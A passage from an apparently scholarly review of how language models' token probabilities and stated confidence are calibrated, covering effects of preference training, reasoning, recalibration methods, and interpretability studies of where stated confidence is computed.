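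OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward (Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots). The two versions were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave them, so the training seems to have changed the model's probabilities more than its knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues found much the same in a short experiment with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that change would turn a probability of 98% into about 83%. The models' original probabilities were too extreme but still carried useful information.

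Not all later training has this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version also trained to imitate good responses to instructions, and a version then trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor responses that people preferred over ones they rejected. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, because all three versions share a base model.

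*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3-4B. Training on example answers cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO made confidence less reliable, as did GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers often use for reasoning models. To make confidence more reliable again, the paper proposes another round of imitation training after reinforcement learning, using the model's own outputs.

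Some commercial models give many of their answers a probability of exactly 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found this for 45.7% of GPT-4o Mini's answers and 22.7% of GPT-4o's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Because these answers all have the same score, the score can't be used to tell which of them are right.

Kalai and colleagues add that developers have a reason to train models to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know," so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then score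 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so "I don't know," which scores 0, would be the better response.

This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain why their probabilities become too high. A student who guesses on every question may still have a good idea of which answers are guesses. A model's probabilities become too high when the training that rewards guessing also rewards it for always making the same guess.

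### Models that reason before answering

Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning disrupts calibration even in base models, which were calibrated on math problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. A model might reach the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and scatter the other 20 across different wrong answers. Its confidence in the most common answer is then 60%, even though the most common answer on problems like this is nearly always right. The theory predicts some disruption, because a model usually can't anticipate the result of a long calculation before starting it.

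Researchers who look only at the tokens of the final answer tend to find the opposite problem. Once a model has written out a mistaken calculation, it can assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong number that follows. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, on three sets of math problems. Averaging token probabilities over the whole response instead gave a lower ECE for every model and dataset, though some differences were within the margin of error. Correct responses had slightly higher probabilities throughout, and these small differences added up.

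That average helps catch mistakes, but it is harder to interpret as confidence in a claim. Two responses that reach the same answer can have different averages because one uses more predictable wording or steps.

Ma and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the model and checks how much its probabilities change. They kept the reasoning fixed and ran the model several times. For each token of the answer, they calculated

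disagreement = entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy of the separate runs

Suppose there are two possible answers, and two runs give the first one probabilities of 95% and 55%. The average is 75%, and the disagreement is about 0.12. If both runs had given it 75%, the disagreement would be 0. The first answer is the more likely one in every run, so counting which answer each run favors would not distinguish the two cases. Ma and colleagues found that dropout detects this kind of uncertainty, although a model with parts switched off is not quite the model that wrote the answer.

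Reasoning models can also be poorly calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, on a set of science questions. Its ECE was 0.383 using average token probabilities, and between 0.320 and 0.339 when the researchers asked it whether its answer was true. For Phi-2, a small model without this training, the corresponding figures were 0.134 and between 0.064 and 0.080. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the gap to reasoning training, but the true-or-false question gave better calibration in both.

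### Correcting the probabilities

Researchers can often improve calibration without changing the model. They collect some answers, grade them, and fit a rule that converts the model's probabilities into better-calibrated ones. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature. In one comparison in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), it lowered the ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded examples were often enough for isotonic regression, which can fit any rule that never gives a higher original probability a lower corrected one. But a rule that worked for one model or set of problems often failed on another.

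Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) changed the model itself in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They started from the idea that a model should be less confident when a question has more than one meaning. They compared the model's internal activity on ambiguous sentences, such as "John and Anna are married," with its activity on clearer versions, such as "John and Anna are married to each other." The average difference gave them a direction associated with ambiguity. They then fine-tuned the model while penalizing changes to its activity in other directions.

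On open-ended questions, the method lowered the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 0.543 to 0.090, measured with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't sort answers into fixed groups. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.127, and a version of the method that used random directions instead of ambiguity directions lowered it to 0.136. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning, and the ambiguity directions added a little more. Nikas and colleagues say they haven't shown that ambiguity works better than other concepts would, or that the directions represent ambiguity.

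The starting error of 0.543 is high. The original model got about 43% of the questions right, so its error would have been only slightly higher, at about 0.57, if it had been certain of every answer. The method may account for part of the error. The researchers used length-normalized probabilities, which can obscure low probabilities for the words that matter, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one on their list.

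### Calibration and strength can come apart

Even perfect calibration wouldn't show that a model's probabilities measure how strongly anything seems true to it, because far simpler systems can be calibrated too. A program that always gives the same probability can be perfectly calibrated without reading the questions. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model with no knowledge of language could satisfy their calibration condition by giving every text the same probability.

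A lookup table can even have some discrimination. For example, a table might record that a model gets 90% of geography questions and 60% of film questions right, and assign those figures as probabilities to the model's next 100 answers in each category. If the model does exactly as well as before, the table is perfectly calibrated on these answers. Its AUROC is 0.70, because right answers are more often about geography than wrong ones are. That is higher than P(IK) scored on three of the four new tasks after training on trivia alone, though the questions were different. But nothing seems true to the table, and it gives every film answer the same probability.

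P(IK) does more than this, since it rose when the model received an article containing the answer. A fixed table of categories would have given the rodeo question the same figure with or without the article. To show that a number reflects how strongly a particular claim seems true to a model, researchers need this kind of evidence about what makes the number change, which calibration alone doesn't provide.

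The success of recalibration supports the same point. With 50 marked answers, a researcher can sometimes turn badly calibrated probabilities into well-calibrated ones without changing the model or what happened inside it when it answered. Recalibration only improves the match between the model's probabilities and a scale, as we should expect if a seeming's strength has no natural percentage attached to it.

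Discrimination is harder to manufacture in this way, because a rule that preserves the order of the answers can't move right answers above wrong ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that good calibration did not necessarily come with a good ranking of errors. If strength can only be ranked, AUROC is the more relevant score, although the lookup table shows that it isn't sufficient either.

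A state can also be strong without being calibrated, since otherwise there could be no strong illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length strongly appear unequal. Someone who treated the strength of that appearance as 95% confidence would be wrong about every such pair.

Seemings can be miscalibrated even without an illusion, because base rates change. In the epidemic example, suppose that people who seem ill always seem so equally strongly, and we label that strength 90%. The label is calibrated during the epidemic but far too high before it, when a much smaller share of the people who seem ill are ill.

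A reliabilist might reply that strength matters for justification only if stronger seemings are more often true, at least in normal conditions. That may be right, but it is a claim about when strength justifies belief, and it doesn't make calibration part of what strength is.

### Claims without an answer key

Measuring calibration requires marking each answer right or wrong, and so does computing ECE or AUROC. Researchers can do this for questions about capital cities and arithmetic, but not for most disputed moral claims. If a model gives 80% to the claim that eating meat is wrong, there is no agreed answer to check it against.

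If researchers used majority opinion as the answer key, they would be measuring how well a model predicts what people think. Next-word training makes this a particular worry, because if 80% of the relevant training text calls an action wrong, a model can minimize its penalty by giving "wrong" a probability of 80%, whether or not the majority is right. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that even their factual tests don't separate the truth from what humans say. Independent evidence can often expose a popular mistake about a factual question, but it is much less clear what could expose one about a moral claim.

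Another approach is to measure how steadily a model favors one answer. In 2023, Nino Scherrer and colleagues asked 28 language models to choose between two actions in more than 1,300 moral scenarios, wording each question several ways. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models chose the commonsense action. In ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie, most were uncertain, though some clearly favored one action.

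Varying the wording matters because a model can give one answer a high probability each time and still have no settled answer. Suppose it gives 99% to telling the truth when the question lists that action first, and 99% to lying when lying comes first. Either result alone would suggest high confidence, but each action's average probability is 50%. Scherrer and colleagues found that some models were uncertain about the commonsense action because their answers depended on how the question was worded.

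Consistent answers across wordings are better evidence than a single token probability that a model is responding to the claim rather than the phrasing. But we still need an answer key to tell whether those answers are correct. Koriat's students were more confident of popular answers even when those answers were wrong. A model could likewise give the same answer to every wording of a moral question because nearly everyone who wrote its training text shared a prejudice.

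Some moral claims are close to uncontroversial, such as that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime they did not commit. Researchers could grade a model's answers about these claims and measure its calibration. But it would be risky to assume the result carries over to disputed claims, since P(IK) often lost its calibration even when moved from trivia to other questions with definite answers.

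## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

A model assigns token probabilities to everything it writes, but it usually states a confidence only when asked. The stated figure can vary from run to run, as Keeling and Street objected, and if the model has only learned which figures people tend to write, the figure is weak evidence of how strongly anything seems true to the model. Its value as evidence therefore depends on what happens inside the model before it states the figure.

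### Ways of asking

Researchers usually ask a model for an answer and its confidence as a percentage in one reply. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, call this direct elicitation. They compare it with two other methods. In self-reflection, the model answers and then rates its answer in a second step. In top-k elicitation, the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers keep the most probable one.

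To compare these methods, they imagine someone who acts on an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. This person gains one point if the answer is right and loses t ÷ (1 − t) points if it is wrong, which is the penalty Kalai and colleagues proposed. Averaging over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives a score that depends on the stated confidence, s:

right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

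A wrong answer loses about 0.19 points at 50% confidence and about 3.6 at 99%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B averaged −2.97 with direct elicitation, −2.05 with self-reflection and −0.25 when it listed three possible answers. Listing three answers worked best for all five models tested. It hardly changed their accuracy or how well their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, so it mainly lowered confidence that had been too high. Perhaps naming other possible answers makes a model less likely to state 95% confidence in its first.

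The scale can also consist of phrases. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had models choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain," each with its own range of probabilities. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, sometimes asked a model how likely it was to solve a problem and told it not to try solving it. This is like asking for Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) in words, while asking a model to rate a finished answer is closer to P(True). With any of these methods, researchers can let the model reason in writing first or tell it not to.

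### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) believed their paper, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, was the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language. For each type of simple addition or subtraction problem, they had the largest version of GPT-3 answer 100 questions and calculated the share it got right. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples, each containing a question, the model's answer and, as the confidence to state, the share it got right on that type of problem.

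The tests covered different kinds of problems and used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. On questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208," the stated confidence scored 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the model's probability for its answer and 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen from the training questions. On multiplication and division, however, stated confidence scored 0.155, worse than the answer probability's 0.104 and about the same as a constant's 0.153.

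Lin and colleagues also warned in this paper that a model might merely imitate a calibrated person. They thought this unlikely for GPT-3 because its abilities were so unlike a person's. It did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on arithmetic like 2 × 3 × 7. If it had copied people's confidence about arithmetic, its stated confidence would have been badly wrong.

But a model that doesn't imitate people can still take a shortcut. The training figures described types of problem, so GPT-3 could have learned which types it tends to get wrong, like the lookup table in the previous section. To test this, Lin and colleagues built a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the format of the numbers. It did worse than GPT-3's stated confidence on multiplication and division (0.177 against 0.127, where lower is better), but almost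 as well on the questions with several answers (0.297 against 0.290).

GPT-3 also became nearly as well calibrated from 50 examples in the prompt as from fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that it already had internal features related to its chance of being right, and only had to learn to report them. The words it used to state its confidence hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced a scale from "lowest" to "highest" with the names "john," "sam," "matt," "dan" and "tom," the results were slightly better.

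### Answers near the top of the scale

Without special training, many models state nearly the same high confidence for everything. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Jon-Paul Cacioli asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage. Six stated at least 95% in more than 87% of their usable replies, and two never gave a low figure in over 500 trials. Offering ten categories instead of a percentage didn't help and disrupted the models' performance on the questions. Cacioli argues that this is worse than poor calibration, because a figure that hardly varies can't measure anything.

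Larger models have had a similar problem. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 91.3% of a set of medical questions correctly, with an ECE of only 3.5 percentage points. On SimpleQA it answered 21.4% correctly, and its ECE was 70.5 points. This implies that its average stated confidence on SimpleQA was about 92%, close to its average on the medical questions. GPT-4o looked calibrated on the medical questions largely because the confidence it usually states happened to match its accuracy there. All twelve models in the study were badly overconfident on SimpleQA, with ECEs from 49 to 84 points.

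Some newer models vary their figures much more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103. It used the whole scale, and its answers were right more often when it stated higher figures. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

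Models often stated 25% confidence on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Several models kept to 25% even though they were right considerably more often. As in the lottery case, a model can arrive at 25% just by counting the options, whether or not one of them stands out.

### First-order and second-order confidence

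Neuroscientists who study decisions have two kinds of theory about where confidence comes from. In first-order theories, a person's confidence comes from the same signal that produced their decision. For example, when someone judges which of two lines is longer, strong evidence for one line leads them both to pick it and to be confident. In second-order theories, a separate process evaluates the decision, partly using other information. Koriat's model is close to a first-order theory, because the considerations that lead a person to an answer also determine their confidence in it.

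The theories differ most clearly on whether confidence can reveal a mistake. If confidence only repeats the signal behind an answer, it can't show that the answer is probably wrong. A second-order process can, which would explain how people catch their own errors just after making them. Second-order confidence can still be biased. People often become more confident in an option because they have chosen it, and Kumaran and colleagues say that language models have a similar bias.

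Kumaran and colleagues take a language model's first-order signal to be the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They also consider whether the model computes its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or evaluates each answer automatically, stores the result, and retrieves it if later asked for a rating.

### Tracing confidence through Gemma 3

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly studied the company's Gemma 3 27B, a model with 62 processing blocks, or layers. The model first answered a set of trivia questions. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break, the ten confidence phrases and, at the end, "Confidence:". The model had to choose a phrase without first writing out any reasoning.

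The experiments focus on two positions in this prompt: the line break right after the answer and the final colon, where the model chooses its phrase. A model's internal state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the model's state there cannot be a response to that request. The researchers used the token after the line break as a control.

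They began with steering, which means adding something to a model's internal state and seeing how its output changes. They averaged the model's state over 25 answers it had rated very high and over 25 it had rated very low, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction shouldn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the direction at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the line break and at layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, as one would expect if the model had stored its confidence at the line break and then passed it on. Steering had no effect at the control token.

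Patching tests whether the state at one position is enough to restore a rating. The researchers took answers the model had rated highly and replaced the numbers representing the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, which dropped confidence to the bottom of the scale. They then put back the original state at a single position and layer. At the line break, this recovered about 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25, while at the control token it recovered none. At the colon, recovery was almost complete in the last layers, but that result is less informative because the model produces its confidence phrase directly from the state there.

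Noising tests whether the model needs the state at a position. The researchers kept the answer unchanged and replaced the state at one position with an average from 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. Replacing the state at the line break or the colon partly disrupted the ratings, but replacing it at the control token did not.

Steering, patching and noising don't rule out that the line break carries information about the answer itself, which the model later uses to work out a rating. To test this, the researchers swapped line-break states between trials. When a question with a high rating received the state from a question with a low one, the model's confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, so the state seems to carry a level of confidence that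 transfers between questions.

Finally, the researchers traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in the control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, mostly at layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to go from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

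These experiments are good evidence that the model stores a level of confidence before the prompt asks for one. It is less clear how much of the final rating comes from this store. Kumaran and colleagues call it the dominant route but not the only one. Yet restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and stopping the colon from drawing on the line break changed only about one rating in five. With the longer prompt, cutting that connection had no effect, perhaps because the information also reached the colon through the hundred or more tokens in between. When the researchers stopped every later token from drawing on the line break, 20% of ratings changed.

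### What the stored confidence adds to token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the stated confidence simply repeated the answer's token probabilities. After length normalization, those probabilities explained 4.9% of the variance in confidence when the model stated it in the same run as its answer, and 8.4% when the model rated the same answers in a separate run. The ratings from the two runs correlated at 0.63, so one run accounted for about 40% of the variance in the other. Stated confidence therefore has a fairly stable component, and the token probabilities explain little of it.

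Other summaries of the probabilities, such as the probability of the least likely token in the answer, made little difference. Six of them together explained 10% of the variance. A probe of the model's state at the line break explained another 38%.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested the position just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first token. Steering, patching and noising at that position had no effect on confidence, whereas a first-order theory implies that they should affect it. The researchers conclude that stated confidence comes from a second-order evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

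This conclusion may be a little too strong. Token probabilities depend on wording, so the model could favor New York to some degree, use that preference both to answer and to rate its answer, and still give ratings that correlate only weakly with the probability of writing "NYC." It would help to know how much of the rating is explained by consistency across samples. It's also unclear how much we could learn from changes just before the answer, because the answer was already in the prompt and stayed the same.

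Even if the evaluation is separate, it isn't necessarily better than token probability. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for its average token probability.

Kumaran and colleagues repeated many of the tests with math and general-knowledge questions, a 0–100 scale and two other models. Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, though steering had a weaker effect. The other model, Magistral Small 24B, reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping again pointed to the line break, but noising it made no difference. Information about confidence built up during the reasoning and was strongest at its end, so the model could probably get it from there instead of from the line break. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain," which left few low ratings to study.

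The study covered only three models, none with more than 27 billion parameters, and most of its experiments suppressed written reasoning. The researchers didn't test how small changes in the wording of the request affect the stored state. The prompt also began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before. Although that isn't a request for a rating, it could encourage the model to evaluate the answer, so the evaluation may be less automatic than it looks.

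### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict a model's chance of getting a question right, which they estimated by having it answer the question 50 times, and another to predict the confidence it stated. A linear probe finds the direction in a model's internal state that best predicts a quantity. They took these states from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer.

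Both probes worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the state along the accuracy direction correlated at 0.80 with how often the model was right, even though this prompt didn't mention confidence. But the two directions were almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Two perpendicular directions could still belong to larger patterns that overlap, so Miao and Ungar also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets. After all ten accuracy directions were removed, the probe kept 96% to 99% of its ability to predict stated confidence. The model has fairly good information about whether it will succeed, but its stated confidence mostly depends on something else. Miao and Ungar describe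 this as a failure to read out what the model already represents.

They then put both tasks in one prompt. This time they found each direction by subtracting the average state for low values from the average for high ones. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 in one layer. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect," but the name is questionable. The prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they measured the states before the model had written either. The instruction to solve the problem might change the states, rather than any reasoning.

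Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, while Miao and Ungar report that it is nearly unrelated to accuracy. These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Kumaran and colleagues' models rated an answer that was already in the prompt, whereas Miao and Ungar's models had to predict whether they could solve a problem. An answer can reveal a lot that the question doesn't, such as that a supposed prime number is even.

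The main findings are also compatible. A model could evaluate its answer, store the result and report it faithfully, even if the evaluation poorly predicts whether the answer is correct. The papers would conflict only if "richer than token probabilities" meant "more accurate," and Gemma's AUROC scores don't support that. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the line break, but they didn't report the angle between the two directions. Measuring it would show whether Miao and Ungar's result also holds after a model has answered.

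Miao and Ungar changed the models' stated confidence by steering along the confidence direction. They moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on math problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. They then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer on each question, which lowered Mistral's ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points and Llama's from 14.9 to 3.7. The models therefore contained information about their accuracy, but the researchers had to connect it to the stated confidence.

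### Training that changes the stated figure

Another way to make that connection is to train the model. Gemma 3 4B is a good test case because it stated a confidence at or near the maximum for 97.7% of trivia questions, and those figures barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). A probe of its internal state separated them much better (0.805). Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had the model answer each of 2,000 other questions ten times, then fine-tuned it to state a confidence between 5% and 95%, depending on how many of the ten answers were right.

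His registered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. This failed, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. Nearly all the remaining examples had high confidence, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence.

Cacioli then tried training on all 2,000 questions, which he had not planned in advance. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. When he shuffled the confidence figures among the training examples, the AUROC was only 0.501, so the model had learned more than a new format. But it now stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%, so it had learned to sort its answers into two groups, not to express degrees of confidence. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. On general-knowledge questions, which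 weren't part of the training, the AUROC was a modest 0.616.

Developers can also reward a model for stating calibrated figures. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 with an objective similar to the Brier score, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues have used reinforcement learning. The Brier score is useful for this because an honest figure gives the best result on average. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states s, the average penalty is

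p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when s equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average and stating 95% costs about 0.36.

If this penalty were the whole reward, a model could avoid it by giving answers that were certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding one point for each right answer solves the problem. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, then scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right score higher. But the model still gains by always giving its most probable answer, so its token probabilities can drift toward 100% while its stated confidence stays calibrated.

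Such a reward makes the stated confidence match the answer key more closely, however the model arrives at it. It could therefore make stated confidence a better credence without making it a better report of how strongly a claim seems true to the model, just as training people to say that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length wouldn't change how the lines look to them.

Reasoning before answering may also improve the confidence a model states. Yoon and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models express their confidence better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, with the same underlying model each time. Its Brier score was 0.141 with low effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Some extra reasoning seems to have helped, but high effort did slightly worse than the standard setting. The Brier score also rewards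 accuracy, so part of the gain may have come from better answers rather than better judgments about them.

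## Where token-based and stated confidence disagree

A model can give an answer a token probability of 0.4 and then state 95% confidence in it. Either one figure is a poor measurement, or the two measure different things. To find out which, researchers have compared the figures over many answers, changed how they measure each one, and tested which figure predicts what the model does next.

### Which figure is better calibrated

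In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that in assistant models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. This may be because the training had made the models' token probabilities too extreme, as it did for GPT-4. But in 2024, Shiyu Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities did better on less common questions, and Miao Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence.

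*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that a comparison of token-based and stated confidence can depend on what text precedes the answer when its token probability is measured. Kim and Kang used a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks the model for its best guess, after "Guess:", and the probability that the guess is correct, after "Probability:". They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and measured the answer's length-normalized probability after different pieces of text, including the original prompt and the bare question followed by "Answer:".

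They did this for five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations. These are the averages:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probability has almost the same ECE after both texts, but the errors run in opposite directions. After the bare question, it averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Changing the text reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 combinations, and clearly reversed which one ranked the answers better in 8.

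Most of the change came from the instructions. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference, and stated confidence still had an AUROC about 0.15 higher than token probability. When Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short guess, token probability had the higher AUROC, by 0.02. With the full original prompt, it was higher by 0.055.

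The *Fight Club* example suggests why. A model can give the right name a low probability because its reply is likely to start with other words. An instruction to write only the answer removes most of these openings. They probably take more probability from some answers than from others, so removing them changes how the answers rank as well as how probable they are. The effect was weaker in base models, perhaps because nobody had trained them to reply in full sentences.

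The grading rule also affects the comparison. On three of the four sets of questions, Kim and Kang compared their usual rule, which accepts an answer that contains the reference answer, with one that requires an exact match. The stricter rule changed the difference in ECE between token-based and stated confidence by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. It lowered measured accuracy, bringing it closer to token probabilities that had been too low.

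Kim and Kang conclude that no text gives a neutral reading, so researchers should choose one that suits their purpose. They recommend judging a model's own answer with the prompt that produced it. With that prompt, token probability ranked answers somewhat better than stated confidence and had a lower average ECE. Tian and colleagues may still be right about the models they tested, but their result shouldn't be treated as a general fact about language models.

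### Overconfidence on hard questions

Question difficulty also affects the comparison. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small models on five benchmarks, using five versions of each prompt. The hardest benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The five assistant models they studied most closely got 16% to 29% of these questions right. The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their average token probability for the same answers.

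Llama 3.2 3B shows the difference most clearly. It got about 23% of the questions right, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 8.5 points, compared with 62.5 points for its stated confidence. All five models remained overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

On the four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was usually calibrated about as well as token-based confidence, or better. The models' high stated confidence may simply have matched their accuracy there, as GPT-4o's did on medical questions.

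Some of the apparent disagreement came from the method of calculating token probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated it both as the raw probability of the chosen option and as that option's share of the total probability on all valid options. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) from the two methods differed by 0.149 on average. The largest gap was for Mistral 7B, whose ECE was 0.891 with one method and 0.066 with the other, for the same answers to the same prompt.

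Stated confidence had a different problem because models did not always state a usable figure. With one version of the prompt, Mistral gave one for only 0.2% of the items on a sentiment test. Averaging over all the prompts would hide this and leave out most of the answers to that version.

### Agreement about individual answers

Calibration doesn't show whether token-based and stated confidence agree about which answers deserve more confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the chosen option's share of the total probability the model gave to all the options.

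The average correlation between token-based and stated confidence was 0.135. At that level, one measure explains less than 2% of the variance in the other. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers first averaged each measure for every combination of model, task and prompt, largely because assistant models tend to have higher averages on both measures than base models. Among assistant models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero.

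A correlation can be low because the two figures measure different things, or because one of them hardly varies. If a model's token probabilities range from 0.5 to 0.99 but it rates its confidence in every answer 9 out of 10, its ratings can't follow its token probabilities, whatever information it has inside. Zhang and colleagues think this happens often, and call stated confidence a lossy channel, meaning that it loses detail between the model's internal state and its words. In their data, models with more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations. But these models' ratings were also further from their token probabilities on average, so variety alone doesn't make the two figures agree.

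Stated confidence correlated slightly more with token probability in assistant models than in base models (an average of 0.172 against 0.118), though the difference could be due to chance. The assistant models' stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 compared with 0.191. A model's stated confidence can therefore follow its token probabilities a little more closely while matching its accuracy less well.

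The researchers also added criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Asking the model to make its rating reflect its final-layer probabilities produced no significant improvement. This suggests that a model can't look up its token probabilities and report them when asked, although it may have misunderstood the technical request.

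Stated confidence can still be useful. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by a rating from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%.

### Stated confidence as a sample

A model draws its stated figure from a probability distribution, but the figure leaves out how likely the alternatives were. This can lose a lot of detail. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report that Qwen3-32B used only eight different figures when it rated its answers on a sentiment test, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

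Their solution is to average over the digits the model could have written:

weighted confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d)

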